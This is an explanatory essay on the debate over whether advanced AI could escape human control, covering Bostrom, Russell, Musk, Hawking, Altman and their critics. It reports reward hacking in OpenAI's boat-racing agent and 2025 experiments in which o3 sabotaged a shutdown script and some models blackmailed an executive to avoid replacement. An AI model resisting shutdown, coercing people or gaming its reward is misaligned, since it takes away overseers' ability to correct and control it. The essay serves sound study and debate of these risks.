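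Bostrom called the premise about survival and resources "instrumental convergence". He imagined a machine that is supposed to make exactly 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could use spare resources to check that there were 32, and then to check again. Each check would be less useful than the last, but the machine would have no reason to stop unless checking had some downside or another action served its goal better. Russell made the same point about survival in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. A robot that fetches coffee would have a reason to survive even without a fear of death, because "it is hard to fetch the coffee if you are dead".

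Bostrom's argument that machines would try to acquire as many resources as possible applies best to a superintelligence without serious competitors. He did not think every machine would do this, since expansion may not be worthwhile where resources are hard to obtain or rivals are equally strong. In a later paper, *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow used decision theory to test the premise on agents with randomly chosen desires. Gallow found a bias towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom had predicted, but only partial support for Bostrom's wider case.

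In January 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* accepted that engineers might also avoid the problem by building machines with limited goals, but denied that this would happen by default, because "maximization is easier to specify than laziness". Companies would also profit from systems that did more. The institute added that a machine would not need a body to act in the world, since anyone with an internet connection can trade shares, hire people and rent computers.

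Russell's main contribution was to explain why a small error in the goal might do great harm. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) pointed out that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it adjusts will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a system divides 100 units of water between a factory and a river. If its objective counts only the factory's output, which rises with every unit, the best solution gives the factory all 100 units and leaves the river dry, even though the objective doesn't reward drying the river. Adding the river to the objective would solve this case, but that fix depends on someone having thought of the river. Russell compared the problem to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

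Russell proposed building machines that try to do what people want but are never certain what that is, and that learn about it from people's choices. Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20 to its owner. If the robot goes ahead, the average result is −5, and if it does nothing, the result is 0. If it lets the owner switch it off whenever the action would be harmful, it gets 10 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 5, so it does better by leaving the off-switch alone. This only works if the owner can tell a harmful action from a useful one, which may be hard when the robot is much cleverer than the owner. Russell claimed proofs only for simple cases, under assumptions that he admitted were not strictly true.

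The weakest part of the control argument in 2016 was its description of a machine that pursues one fixed goal without limit. No such system existed at the time, and nobody knew whether deep learning would produce one.

### What Hawking, Musk and Altman made of the argument

Hawking summarized the concern in one sentence: "The real risk with AI isn't malice, but competence." He compared humanity to ants whose hill lies in the way of a hydroelectric project run by people who have nothing against ants. The passage is in his last book, published in October 2018, months after his death, and is quoted in the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018). He had already used it in 2015 to answer a teacher who complained about press coverage, according to a Future of Life Institute page.

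But Hawking also said at Cambridge, and repeated in the book, that AI could develop "a will of its own". The control argument doesn't depend on this. Russell's coffee robot resists the off-switch because of the goal people gave it. A reader who hears of machines developing a will is likely to imagine the rebellion that Hawking told the teacher to forget about.

Musk came closest to Bostrom's reasoning on 27 February 2018, when he complained on Twitter about the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who had dismissed his warnings. Musk wrote that Pinker had confused narrow AI, such as the software in a car, with general AI that has an "open-ended utility function" (Morris, 2018, *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker*). A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes, and with an open-ended one a higher score is always possible. The distinction matters a great deal to the argument, but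 few people who had not read Bostrom could have understood the tweet.

In a New Yorker profile of October 2016, quoted by SFist (2016), Altman listed "A.I. that attacks us" among the ways his friends thought the world might end, and said that he kept guns, gold and gas masks in case of disaster. In *The Merge* (December 2017), he argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. This assumes that AI would want to dominate. Bostrom's argument is stronger because it doesn't need that assumption. He had tried to show why a machine might take over even if all it wanted was paperclips.

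### OpenAI's boat race

OpenAI found a small real example of a wrong goal in 2016 while training programs to play video games. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described it on 21 December in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

The game was CoastRunners, a boat race. Most people would think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score points by hitting targets along the route, not by getting round the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with racing well, so they rewarded their program for points and let it learn by trial and error. It found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players, and higher than it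 could have earned by completing the course normally.

The case supports the premise about incomplete goals fairly well. The researchers knew about the danger, since Amodei had published a paper on it six months earlier, yet they still chose a bad measure for a very simple game. The program had learned to do what the reward encouraged. Google DeepMind (2020) later explained that the points for targets had changed the optimal strategy, so even a perfect player would have gone in circles. Making the program more capable without changing the reward would therefore not have stopped the circling.

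The boat is much weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. The program did not try to keep itself running or acquire anything outside the game. It had no representation of what its makers wanted, whereas a more capable system might understand their wishes very well. Bostrom would reply that a system can understand a wish without sharing it. The researchers could see what had gone wrong by watching the screen, and they suggested several remedies, such as having the program imitate human players or letting people rate its performance. Metz wrote in the New York Times in 2018 that behaviour of this kind raised "grave concerns" about superintelligence. The boat does give a reason for concern, but it can't show whether people could still notice and correct such a mistake in a system cleverer than they are.

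A substitute measure is "unhackable" if a system can never score better on it while doing worse at the real goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a theoretical paper from 2022, proved that when a system is free to adopt any behaviour, including random mixtures, two different measures can meet this condition only if one of them gives every behaviour the same score, which would make it useless as a goal. So almost every substitute can go wrong somewhere. The theorem does not show how bad the result would be, or whether a particular system would find it.

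### The researchers' version

Amodei's earlier paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, came out in June 2016. He wrote it with Olah and other colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They thought that talk of superintelligence had made the discussion speculative and imprecise, so they wrote instead about accidents, meaning unintended harm that results from poor design. The paper describes five problems, using the example of an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

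| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The goal covers one task and ignores everything else | It knocks over a vase because that is quicker |
| Reward hacking | The system scores well without doing what its designers meant | It switches off its vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | People cannot check the work often enough | It has to bin sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and can seldom ask |
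| Safe exploration | Some experiments do damage while the system is learning | It tries a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | It follows its office habits on a factory floor |

Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective, like the boat's points. Oversight becomes a problem when the designers know what they want but can't practically check for it every time. With exploration and distributional shift, the objective may be fine, but the way the system learns causes the problem.

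The obvious solutions have their own problems. Designers could penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, measured by the difference between the office's present and original states. But then the robot would also try to stop everybody else from changing anything. They could instead penalise it for having influence, using a measure from information theory called empowerment. But by that measure, a button that cuts off the electricity to a million homes gives the robot only one bit of influence, because the robot can either press it or not.

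In November 2017, *AI Safety Gridworlds* turned several of these problems into small computer games. Two learning programs became good at earning the reward they could see but failed the tests of whether they did what the designers wanted. The researchers had expected this because neither program had any mechanism for dealing with such problems.

*Concrete Problems* shows that some people who worked on AI shared much of one of Musk's worries, though his critics sometimes suggested otherwise. They accepted that designers would often get the goal wrong, and expected this to matter more as systems became more independent. They also noted that a machine whose reward depends on a person might have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. They left out human extinction, but in July 2017 Amodei, one of the group, said that nothing in principle prevented the catastrophe Bostrom feared. ControlAI,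 a group that campaigns for limits on AI, includes the remark in a collection of dated quotations.

In 2016 there was almost no experimental evidence on whether machines would protect themselves, but by 2025 there was some. That year Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 model often sabotaged the script and carried on. It did so much less often, but still sometimes, when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown. Also in 2025, Anthropic, which Amodei now runs, placed models from several developers in a fictional firm, and some of them blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. These results fit the premise that a system can resist shutdown without anybody programming it to value survival. But both situations were artificial, and the models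 may have been imitating their training text, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. Amodei said in January 2026 that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023.

### Speed

At SXSW Musk said that AI "scares the hell out of me" and that it was improving exponentially, according to SXSW (2018). His evidence was very fast progress at a single game, Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any records of human games, had beaten the earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to none, he said in remarks quoted in SecurityBrief Asia's *Musk says AI 'more dangerous than nukes'*.

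Good's "intelligence explosion" would be faster still. MIRI's response describes how it might work. A system that discovered a quicker way to do its own calculations could install the improvement, restart and look for the next one, which a brain surgeon cannot do to himself. In November 2017 Hawking told Wired that people already design computer viruses, so somebody would design AI that improves and replicates itself. He feared that it "may replace humans altogether", a phrase The Independent quoted in its headline.

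Altman expected rapid change for a more ordinary reason. He wrote that computing hardware and the number of clever people working on AI were both growing exponentially, and that "double exponential functions get away from you fast". He used the term loosely. If each of two quantities doubles every two years, their product doubles every year, which is still ordinary exponential growth. In a double exponential such as 2^(2^*t*), the doublings themselves speed up, and the values at *t* = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Growth of that kind requires progress to speed up further progress. Altman mentioned such a loop elsewhere in the essay, where AI helps to design better chips, and his conclusion depends more on that loop than on the two trends he cited.

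Speed matters because people usually make technology safe by noticing mistakes and correcting them, as OpenAI could with its boat, and this takes time. Greg Brockman, another founder of OpenAI, called rapid change the "core danger" of AGI in June 2018, because people could end up somewhere undesirable before they realised where they were heading. AI researchers disagreed widely about when AGI might arrive. On 6 November 2017, Hawking told the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, that AI could be the best or the worst event in the history of civilisation and "we just don't know", according to Detrick (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty*.

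### Who would hold the power

In April 2018 Musk promoted the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, in which he said that a company or small group with "godlike" superintelligence could take over the world. He added that a human dictator eventually dies, but an AI would live forever, and people would have "an immortal dictator" they could never escape (full passage in Live Science, *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'*). Musk moved within a couple of sentences from people who rule by means of AI to an AI that rules people, so it was easy for Fortune (2018) to misread him as saying that the developers would become the immortal dictator.

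The difference matters because the two dangers partly exclude each other. A company can rule the world through a superintelligence only if it has solved the control problem. If it hasn't, the company is in as much danger as everyone else. In April 2014 Russell wrote that AI's short-term impact "depends on who controls it", and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all".

The remedies also conflict. In the film, Musk said the "least scary future" he could think of was one with "democratized AI", according to Inverse. Altman had argued that many AIs could probably stop an occasional bad one, just as the decent majority of people can together contain the rest. Spreading AI widely makes sense if the danger is a villain with a monopoly, but if nobody can control such systems, it creates more chances for something to go wrong. A critic on the Future of Life Institute's website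 complained that both sides talked about who would "use" a superhuman intelligence "as if it were a microwave or something".

Hawking's position had a similar difficulty. He warned in Cambridge and again in Lisbon that AI could help the few oppress the many. But in March 2017 he told The Times that dealing with AI might take "some form of world government" (World Economic Forum, 2017), and a government strong enough to control AI would itself be a great concentration of power.

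Altman saw how his position looked from outside. In 2016 he said that if he were not involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him. The Common Reader's *The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World* quotes the remark in much ruder words.

### Joining brains to machines

Musk's most unusual remedy was Neuralink, the company he unveiled in 2017 to connect brains to computers. He reasoned that people already extend their minds with phones and computers but can only pass information to them slowly, by typing or speaking. A direct connection would be much faster, so it might let people keep up with AI. At SXSW he said that superintelligence had to be "symbiotic with humanity", and he called this the most pressing existential crisis.

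Altman supported the general idea in *The Merge*. He argued that if conflict arises because people and AI are separate species, they should become "one team", and he thought this was probably the best case for humanity. He counted both electrodes in the brain and close friendship with a chatbot as merging. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objected that people can be friends with a chatbot without merging with it.

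The main objection to connecting people's brains to AI is that the connection doesn't give the machine better goals. Russell made this point about teams of people and AI, not implants, writing that teamwork is impossible when the partners' values conflict, so anyone who proposes a team has assumed that the control problem is solved. The objection seems even stronger for implants, because a fast connection to people's brains would give a machine with the wrong goals a new way to influence them, and people wouldn't need the connection to protect them from a machine with the right goals.

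The human in the partnership would also be slower than the AI. Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, said in March 2018 that to compete with AI, human minds would have to change so much that nothing recognisably human remained. Brain implants may still be worth having for other reasons, such as helping paralysed people to communicate, but Musk no longer seems to count on them to keep people in charge. In February 2026 he said it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control" over something vastly more intelligent than humans.

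## Why did others reject the warnings?

Few critics answered the control argument premise by premise. Most thought that losing control of AI was the wrong thing to worry about. They said that the danger was too distant, that alarm would delay AI's benefits, that being intelligent doesn't make a system want to dominate, that nobody could test the claim, or that the warnings drew attention away from harm AI was already doing.

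Optimists and sceptics tended to raise different objections. Zuckerberg, an optimist, worried about what people would lose if fear slowed AI down. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a sceptic, thought that nobody knew how to build the machines the warnings described, and he expected even useful robots to spread slowly. Andrew Ng, the chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, was both an optimist and a sceptic. The researcher Kate Crawford was not an optimist, and her complaint about present harms would stand even if superintelligence were possible.

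### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he joined Baidu. In a February 2015 interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He pointed to machine translation, where the best systems had read more text than a person could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need very different algorithms.

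Ng used the Mars comparison again in San Francisco on 9 March 2016, the day after AlphaGo won its first game against Lee Sedol. He said he didn't object to other people starting a committee on killer robots, "but I don't want to be on it". Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng was more worried about jobs, which he expected AI to start replacing within a couple of years, and that he suggested governments might pay people to study. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he nevertheless called himself "wildly optimistic" about a society full of machine intelligence.

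Andrew Ng's comparison of AI risk to crowding on Mars implied that the danger was centuries away and that nobody could usefully work on it yet, just as nobody can do anything about crowding on Mars until there are colonies there. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, complained that Ng had picked a problem that would be absurd to work on, when the question was whether work on AI safety was absurd too. In early 2015 it was reasonable to suspect that it was. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out sixteen months later, and by the end of 2017 researchers were running experiments on several of its problems. Ng could still have said that nobody knew whether solutions for cleaning robots would work on a superintelligence.

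Those who warned could reply to the forecast, as MIRI did in January 2017, that people would lose little by starting early if the dangers were easy to avert, and would lose a lot by starting late if they were hard. This is right but incomplete, because it leaves out what else the researchers could have done with their time. Distance is a good reason to wait only if the machines will clearly take longer to arrive than people need to make them safe. Waiting a few decades is harmless if people have centuries to spare, but not if both take about thirty years. So Ng's argument depended heavily on his figure of "hundreds of years", which he had offered along with "maybe thousands" and "I don't know".

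Ng's estimate has since come down. In March 2026 he said that AGI was decades away, according to the headline of QOSHE's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026). The two estimates are not directly comparable, since in 2015 he was talking about AI that turns evil, but the change is large. But his *Written Statement* to a US Senate forum in 2023 still referred to "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe", and in September 2026 he was dismissing warnings of extinction as science fiction, according to Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026). His view stayed the same while his estimate fell from centuries to decades, so the distance probably wasn't his main reason for rejecting the warnings.

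Gates used the same argument more cautiously. In September 2017 he said that the control problem was not imminent but could eventually emerge. He changed his mind in August 2026, telling GeekWire that he had expected loss of control to be a problem for "many years from now" and no longer believed that. The Next Web's *How Bill Gates uses AI* quotes him as saying "we're seeing lack of control". In a January 2015 interview, quoted in the LessWrong post *Bill Gates*, he had said he was "certainly not" among those who wanted to slow AI down. But in his 2026 memo he wrote that he would probably support a credible plan to slow it globally, though he didn't expect one, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026).

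Gates accepted that the danger's distance could stop being a reason to reject the warnings, and the argument from distance works only if one accepts this, though one man's change of mind doesn't prove that the danger is near. LeCun seems to have held a similar view. According to one viewer's summary in the LessWrong discussion, he agreed with Musk that there would be important issues once human-level AI was close, and thought that until then people should discuss them without acting. That policy depends on somebody noticing when human-level AI is close, and LeCun had misjudged the state of computer Go, in his own field, by three months.

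### What a year's delay would cost

Zuckerberg's objection applied no matter when advanced AI might arrive. He feared that panic would hold back self-driving cars and AI in health care, and each year of such a delay would harm people.

Musk used this argument himself when it suited him. On a Tesla earnings call in 2018, he scolded journalists for not writing about the deaths that self-driving technology could prevent. Metz notes that two people had by then died in crashes of Teslas using the technology.

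The objection is sound in principle, but Zuckerberg never said how much harm a delay would do or what he was weighing that harm against. This report's own rough calculation, using round numbers, gives some idea of the scale. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year. If AI driving would prevent 90 per cent of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 1.2 million × 0.9 = 1.08 million deaths. That is 0.0144 per cent of the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017. The delay would therefore save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it lowered the risk of everyone dying by 0.014 percentage points, or about one chance in 7,000.

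This assumes that slowing AI research by a year delays safe driving by a full year. It counts only people now alive, gives every life equal weight, and treats a small chance of everyone dying as equivalent to the certain death of a proportionate number of people. It does not assume that everyone buys a self-driving car at once. A delay moves adoption back by a year, so if road deaths would otherwise stay constant, the total number of extra deaths is the same however slowly the cars spread, but those deaths occur over decades.

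| Assumption | Lives lost through a year's delay | Fall in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.08 million | 0.014 percentage points |
| Only a tenth of the delay reaches driving | 108,000 | 0.0014 percentage points |
| AI would also save 10 million patients a year | 11.08 million | 0.15 percentage points |
| 75 billion lives are at stake, because future generations count | 1.08 million | 0.0014 percentage points |

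The second row may be closest to the 2017 dispute. Driver assistance is narrow AI, and a company could keep improving it while others slowed their work on general systems. Medicine supports the opposite conclusion, and could easily matter more than cars.

The total risk matters more than any of these adjustments. For someone who puts it at 5 per cent, a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes at least about 1/350 of that risk. Someone who puts it below 0.014 per cent should reject the delay even if it would remove the risk completely. A delay may also achieve nothing if nobody uses the time for safety research, and it could do harm if careful developers stop while careless ones carry on.

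So an optimist who uses this argument needs to be very confident that the danger is small, or that delay wouldn't reduce it. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said there was "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday. He called AI leaders who warned of one irresponsible, the word Zuckerberg had used nine years earlier (Hong (2026), in *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons*). The argument from delay would hold if the chance were zero, but it takes a lot of evidence to show that a new technology has less than one chance in 7,000 of going terribly wrong, and neither man offered that.

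Since Musk had asked for oversight and not a ban, Zuckerberg would also have had to show how much delay oversight would cause.

### Why would a machine want to dominate?

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thought the warnings confused intelligence with motivation. In his book *Enlightenment Now*, published in February 2018, he defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He argued that humans are both clever and fond of power because evolution made them compete. Since engineers design AI, he saw no reason why it should want to enslave anybody. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American essay by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, made much the same case, arguing that animals evolved a drive for dominance and that an AI would have one only if people built it in.

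Pinker started from a claim almost identical to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. He inferred that an intelligent machine need not have bad goals. That is correct, as is Bostrom's inference that it need not have good ones. They disagreed about whether a machine needs a desire for power to seize it. Those who warned of the risks answered that a badly specified goal is enough.

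Russell gave LeCun a version of this answer in an online argument about the essay. He took his coffee robot, which is rewarded only for fetching coffee, and added a person who might switch it off and a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance of being switched off is 1 per cent, the robot can expect 0.99 points if it leaves the person alone and 1 point if it presses the button. It therefore presses the button, though it feels no hatred and has no survival instinct.

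LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would leave out a safeguard. He is clearly right about Russell's example, since any penalty above 0.01 points for disabling a person would stop the robot. He also expected engineers to find and correct their mistakes, as they do with other machines. But the penalty works because the example has one harmful action, and it is obvious. A designer has to foresee a harm to penalise it, or else notice it in time to act.

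Pinker also found it absurd that a machine could be brilliant enough to take over the world yet stupid enough to misunderstand what people had asked it to do. Brooks (2017) agreed, calling it "just plain dumb" to imagine that a program could subvert human society without understanding the trouble it was causing. Today's language models understand ordinary requests very well, which partly supports their argument. But models do not always follow instructions they understand. For example, o3 sometimes sabotaged Palisade's shutdown script against plain instructions.

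The objection is strongest against the popular versions of the warning. Hawking, who warned of AI with "a will of its own," and Altman, who described two species fighting for dominance, both assumed the motive that Pinker and LeCun said AI would lack. Russell did not assume it, and LeCun's only remaining answer to him was confidence in engineers. That confidence may be justified if AI improves slowly and its mistakes are easy to see.

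Some critics attributed the fear to the psychology of the people who held it. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in BuzzFeed in December 2017 that Silicon Valley's billionaires imagined an AI that would stop at nothing because they ran their own companies that way. In his view, they had created "a devil in their own image". The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in January 2018, in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, that such resemblances are too easy to find. By the same method, he argued, one could say that physicists believe in chain reactions because the atomic bomb project snowballed. He added that the theory of AI risk came from Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that technology magnates took it up later.

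Alexander was right that the origin of a fear doesn't show whether the danger is real. Several of his readers thought he had missed Chiang's point, which was mainly about capitalism. One of them also thought Chiang had made a claim that deserved an answer, that superintelligence was so poorly defined that people could imagine it in almost any form with equal justification, such as a kind genie or a mathematician who only proved theorems. Another reader replied that if it could take any of a billion forms, it would be odd to assume that most of them were safe.

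### Brooks on bad predictions

In September 2017, three months before Chiang's article, Brooks published an essay that argued much more fully against vague claims about future AI. He had run MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and founded two robot companies, and he wanted machines with general intelligence to exist. He thought they were possible in principle but that people might not be clever enough to build them. MIT Technology Review published a shortened version of the essay as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017).

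One of the seven mistakes is to imagine magic. Brooks asks what Isaac Newton would make of an iPhone. Newton would see it glow, play music and do sums, but he couldn't explain any of this, so he wouldn't know its limits. He might think it could run forever or turn lead into gold. Brooks thought people talked about AGI in the same way. When he doubted that it would be dangerous, they told him he didn't understand how powerful it would be. He said no evidence could refute this reply, and called it "a faith-based argument, not a scientific argument".

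Another mistake is to judge a machine as one would a person. Someone who can say that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether it is edible. A 2017 program that produced the same caption could do neither. Brooks thought people who heard about AlphaGo made the same mistake when they credited it with the general abilities of a human Go champion.

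Brooks's best example concerns exponential growth. An iPod that cost $400 or less held 10 gigabytes of music in 2002, 20 in 2003, 40 in 2004, 80 in 2006 and 160 in 2007. Brooks used to show these figures to sponsors and extrapolate. Ten more yearly doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the top iPhone of that year had 256. Growth had stopped when the device could hold any reasonable person's music and videos, because nobody would pay for more. Brooks thought that progress in AI could not be extrapolated either, because deep learning was "an isolated event" that had taken thirty years to develop, and no law governed when the next one would come.

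He also denied that superintelligence could arrive as a surprise, because "somewhat less intelligent, less belligerent machines" would come long before evil ones, and people would adjust to each kind as it came. He thought nearly everyone underestimated how long technology takes to spread. Factories, for example, still ran on control equipment based on a 1968 design.

These are good warnings about careless forecasting, including Musk's remarks about exponential progress, but they are weaker as reasons for calm. If nobody knows the properties of AGI, nobody can be sure it is safe. The iPod example shows that a trend can stop, but Brooks needed to show that the trend in AI would. He could fairly say that "you don't understand how powerful it will be" can't be tested, but this objection doesn't apply to the whole control argument. Researchers have tested whether learning systems exploit badly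 chosen rewards or resist being switched off.

Brooks made his beliefs more testable than most people in the dispute did. On 1 January 2018 he began publishing dated forecasts in *My Dated Predictions*. In the website version of the 2017 essay, he had also given a measure of how far away self-improving AI was, writing that no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student one month into a first programming class.

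That measure is now badly out of date. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026) reports that Gates, who says he knows coding better than any other subject, looked closely at Anthropic's coding tool that year and found it "in a meaningful sense better than I am". Deep learning was not an isolated event in the sense Brooks meant.

His views on how slowly machines are adopted have held up better. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that machines were not about to replace the world's drivers or eliminate coding as a job. A program can write excellent code for some time before employers reorganise their work around it. But slow deployment is more reassuring about jobs than about loss of control, because a system could do harm through the internet long before robots replaced factory equipment.

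Sceptics still point to the lack of evidence. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, criticised two publications from that year that predicted catastrophe, objecting that nobody had observed the phenomena that the reasoning from Good to Bostrom requires. This lack of evidence weakens any confident prediction of doom, but it is a less convincing reason not to prepare, because anyone who waits to see an intelligence explosion before taking precautions will probably take them too late.

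### The debate in Palm Springs

Brooks debated Sam Harris at Jeff Bezos's conference in Palm Springs in March 2018. In the few lines of the debate that Metz reports, Brooks accused Harris of making up the danger that an arms race would leave too little time for safety work, and implied that the argument was unscientific because nobody could prove it right or wrong. Harris replied, "I would take this personally, if it actually made sense."

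After a moderator stopped the quarrel and invited questions, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, attacked Harris's position for three minutes. He said AI systems were so limited that it made no sense to spend so much time worrying about superintelligence. He also said that the people who sided with Musk were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the idea that anyone should start worrying was "very much a fringe argument".

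Etzioni's claim about who held which view could be checked, and it was too strong. Russell and Selman, both AI scientists, took the risk seriously. Metz reports in the same article that DeepMind and OpenAI both had AI safety research groups. Surveys of researchers give a better idea of how common the worry was than either side's list of names, though a minority of experts can be right.

Brooks had a point about Harris's conclusion, since in 2018 nobody could measure how much time the safety work would need. But Harris's premise was about how companies and governments behave when they compete, which people could observe without waiting for superintelligence. Gates described the situation Harris was worried about when he told GeekWire in 2026 what he heard from people in the industry: "if everybody else would slow down, maybe I would, too".

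Gates's account also weakens Brooks's claim that people would adjust as the machines improved. Gates said AI developers had long named points at which they would stop and think, such as when AI made it easier to build a biological weapon or when people began to lose control of it. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said, adding that almost nobody was saying so openly. He was campaigning for new laws, so he had reason to put this strongly. Still, a danger can arrive gradually, as Brooks predicted, without people doing much about it.

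### Harm that AI was already doing

In June 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, accused Musk and Bostrom of distracting people. In her New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, she wrote that their warnings had attracted millions of dollars and prompted many conferences while engineers were building sexism and racism into the algorithms that sort people at work and in court. She added that "the threats are here" for people who already faced bias, but that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat was perhaps a predator smarter than themselves.

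She made a more careful case that October in the journal *Nature*, with the law professor Ryan Calo. Crawford and Calo pointed out that hospitals, courts and employers were already using AI, but nobody had an agreed method for measuring its lasting effects on people. They cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that many American judges used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. ProPublica found that the software was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as white ones. Chicago police used an algorithm to list people who might be involved in a shooting. A study found that the list made the people on it more likely to become police targets and did not reduce crime.

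They described a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It usually worked well, but it advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always moved these patients straight into intensive care, so its records rarely listed them as needing further care, and the program learned from those records that they were at low risk.

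Crawford and Calo wanted researchers from law, sociology and other fields to study each system together with its surroundings, including the hospital's rules and the history of the police data, and to ask whether anybody should build it at all. They wanted governments, foundations and companies to pay for far more of this work. They did not think a cleverer algorithm was the answer. They saw some value in thought experiments about superintelligence but said these had dominated public debate.

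All of this was true and important, but it doesn't show that the long-term danger is unreal. With both the pneumonia program and OpenAI's boat, the designers chose a measure that seemed to stand for what they wanted, and the system followed the measure. Crawford was partly studying in courts and hospitals the same kind of failure that *Concrete Problems* studied in laboratories, so the accusation of distraction may have kept apart people who could have helped each other. The philosopher Huw Price later asked, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

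Whether the warnings distracted anyone is a factual question, but for years both sides only asserted their answers. MIRI thought in 2017 that attention to one danger of AI would probably draw attention to the others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on the question, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in a single style so that only the content would differ. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

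In every group of the last and largest experiment, people thought AI more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so. The catastrophe headlines did make people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of present harms is the test of distraction:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted P value |
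|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. These values are adjusted because anyone who tests many hypotheses will find some effects by luck, and Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69. If the warnings distracted people, the effects should be negative, but only one is. It narrowly misses the usual threshold, and it disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with more people. The one clearly significant effect is positive, as MIRI would have predicted, but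 it also faded in the repeat test.

This is fairly good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or jobs, but it doesn't test everything Crawford meant. The participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, which is very different from years of coverage. They could also rate every risk as high, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. Crawford and Calo complained that fears about the future were distracting researchers, and a survey of the public can't show whether that was true. To show that Musk's $10 million took money away from the study of present harms, one would need to know what he would otherwise have done with it, and he might well have spent it on something unrelated to AI.

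Warnings of extinction may be a poor way to interest the public in AI's risks. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when these dealt with nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. They argued that years of talk about existential risk had not produced lasting public action. If so, those who warned of extinction had their own reasons to pay attention to the subjects Crawford raised.

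People who are sceptical of superintelligence can still worry about the companies that pursue it. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls superintelligence a fairy tale, but he has come to favour intervention against the AI laboratories because he thinks their reckless experiments in pursuit of it do harm.

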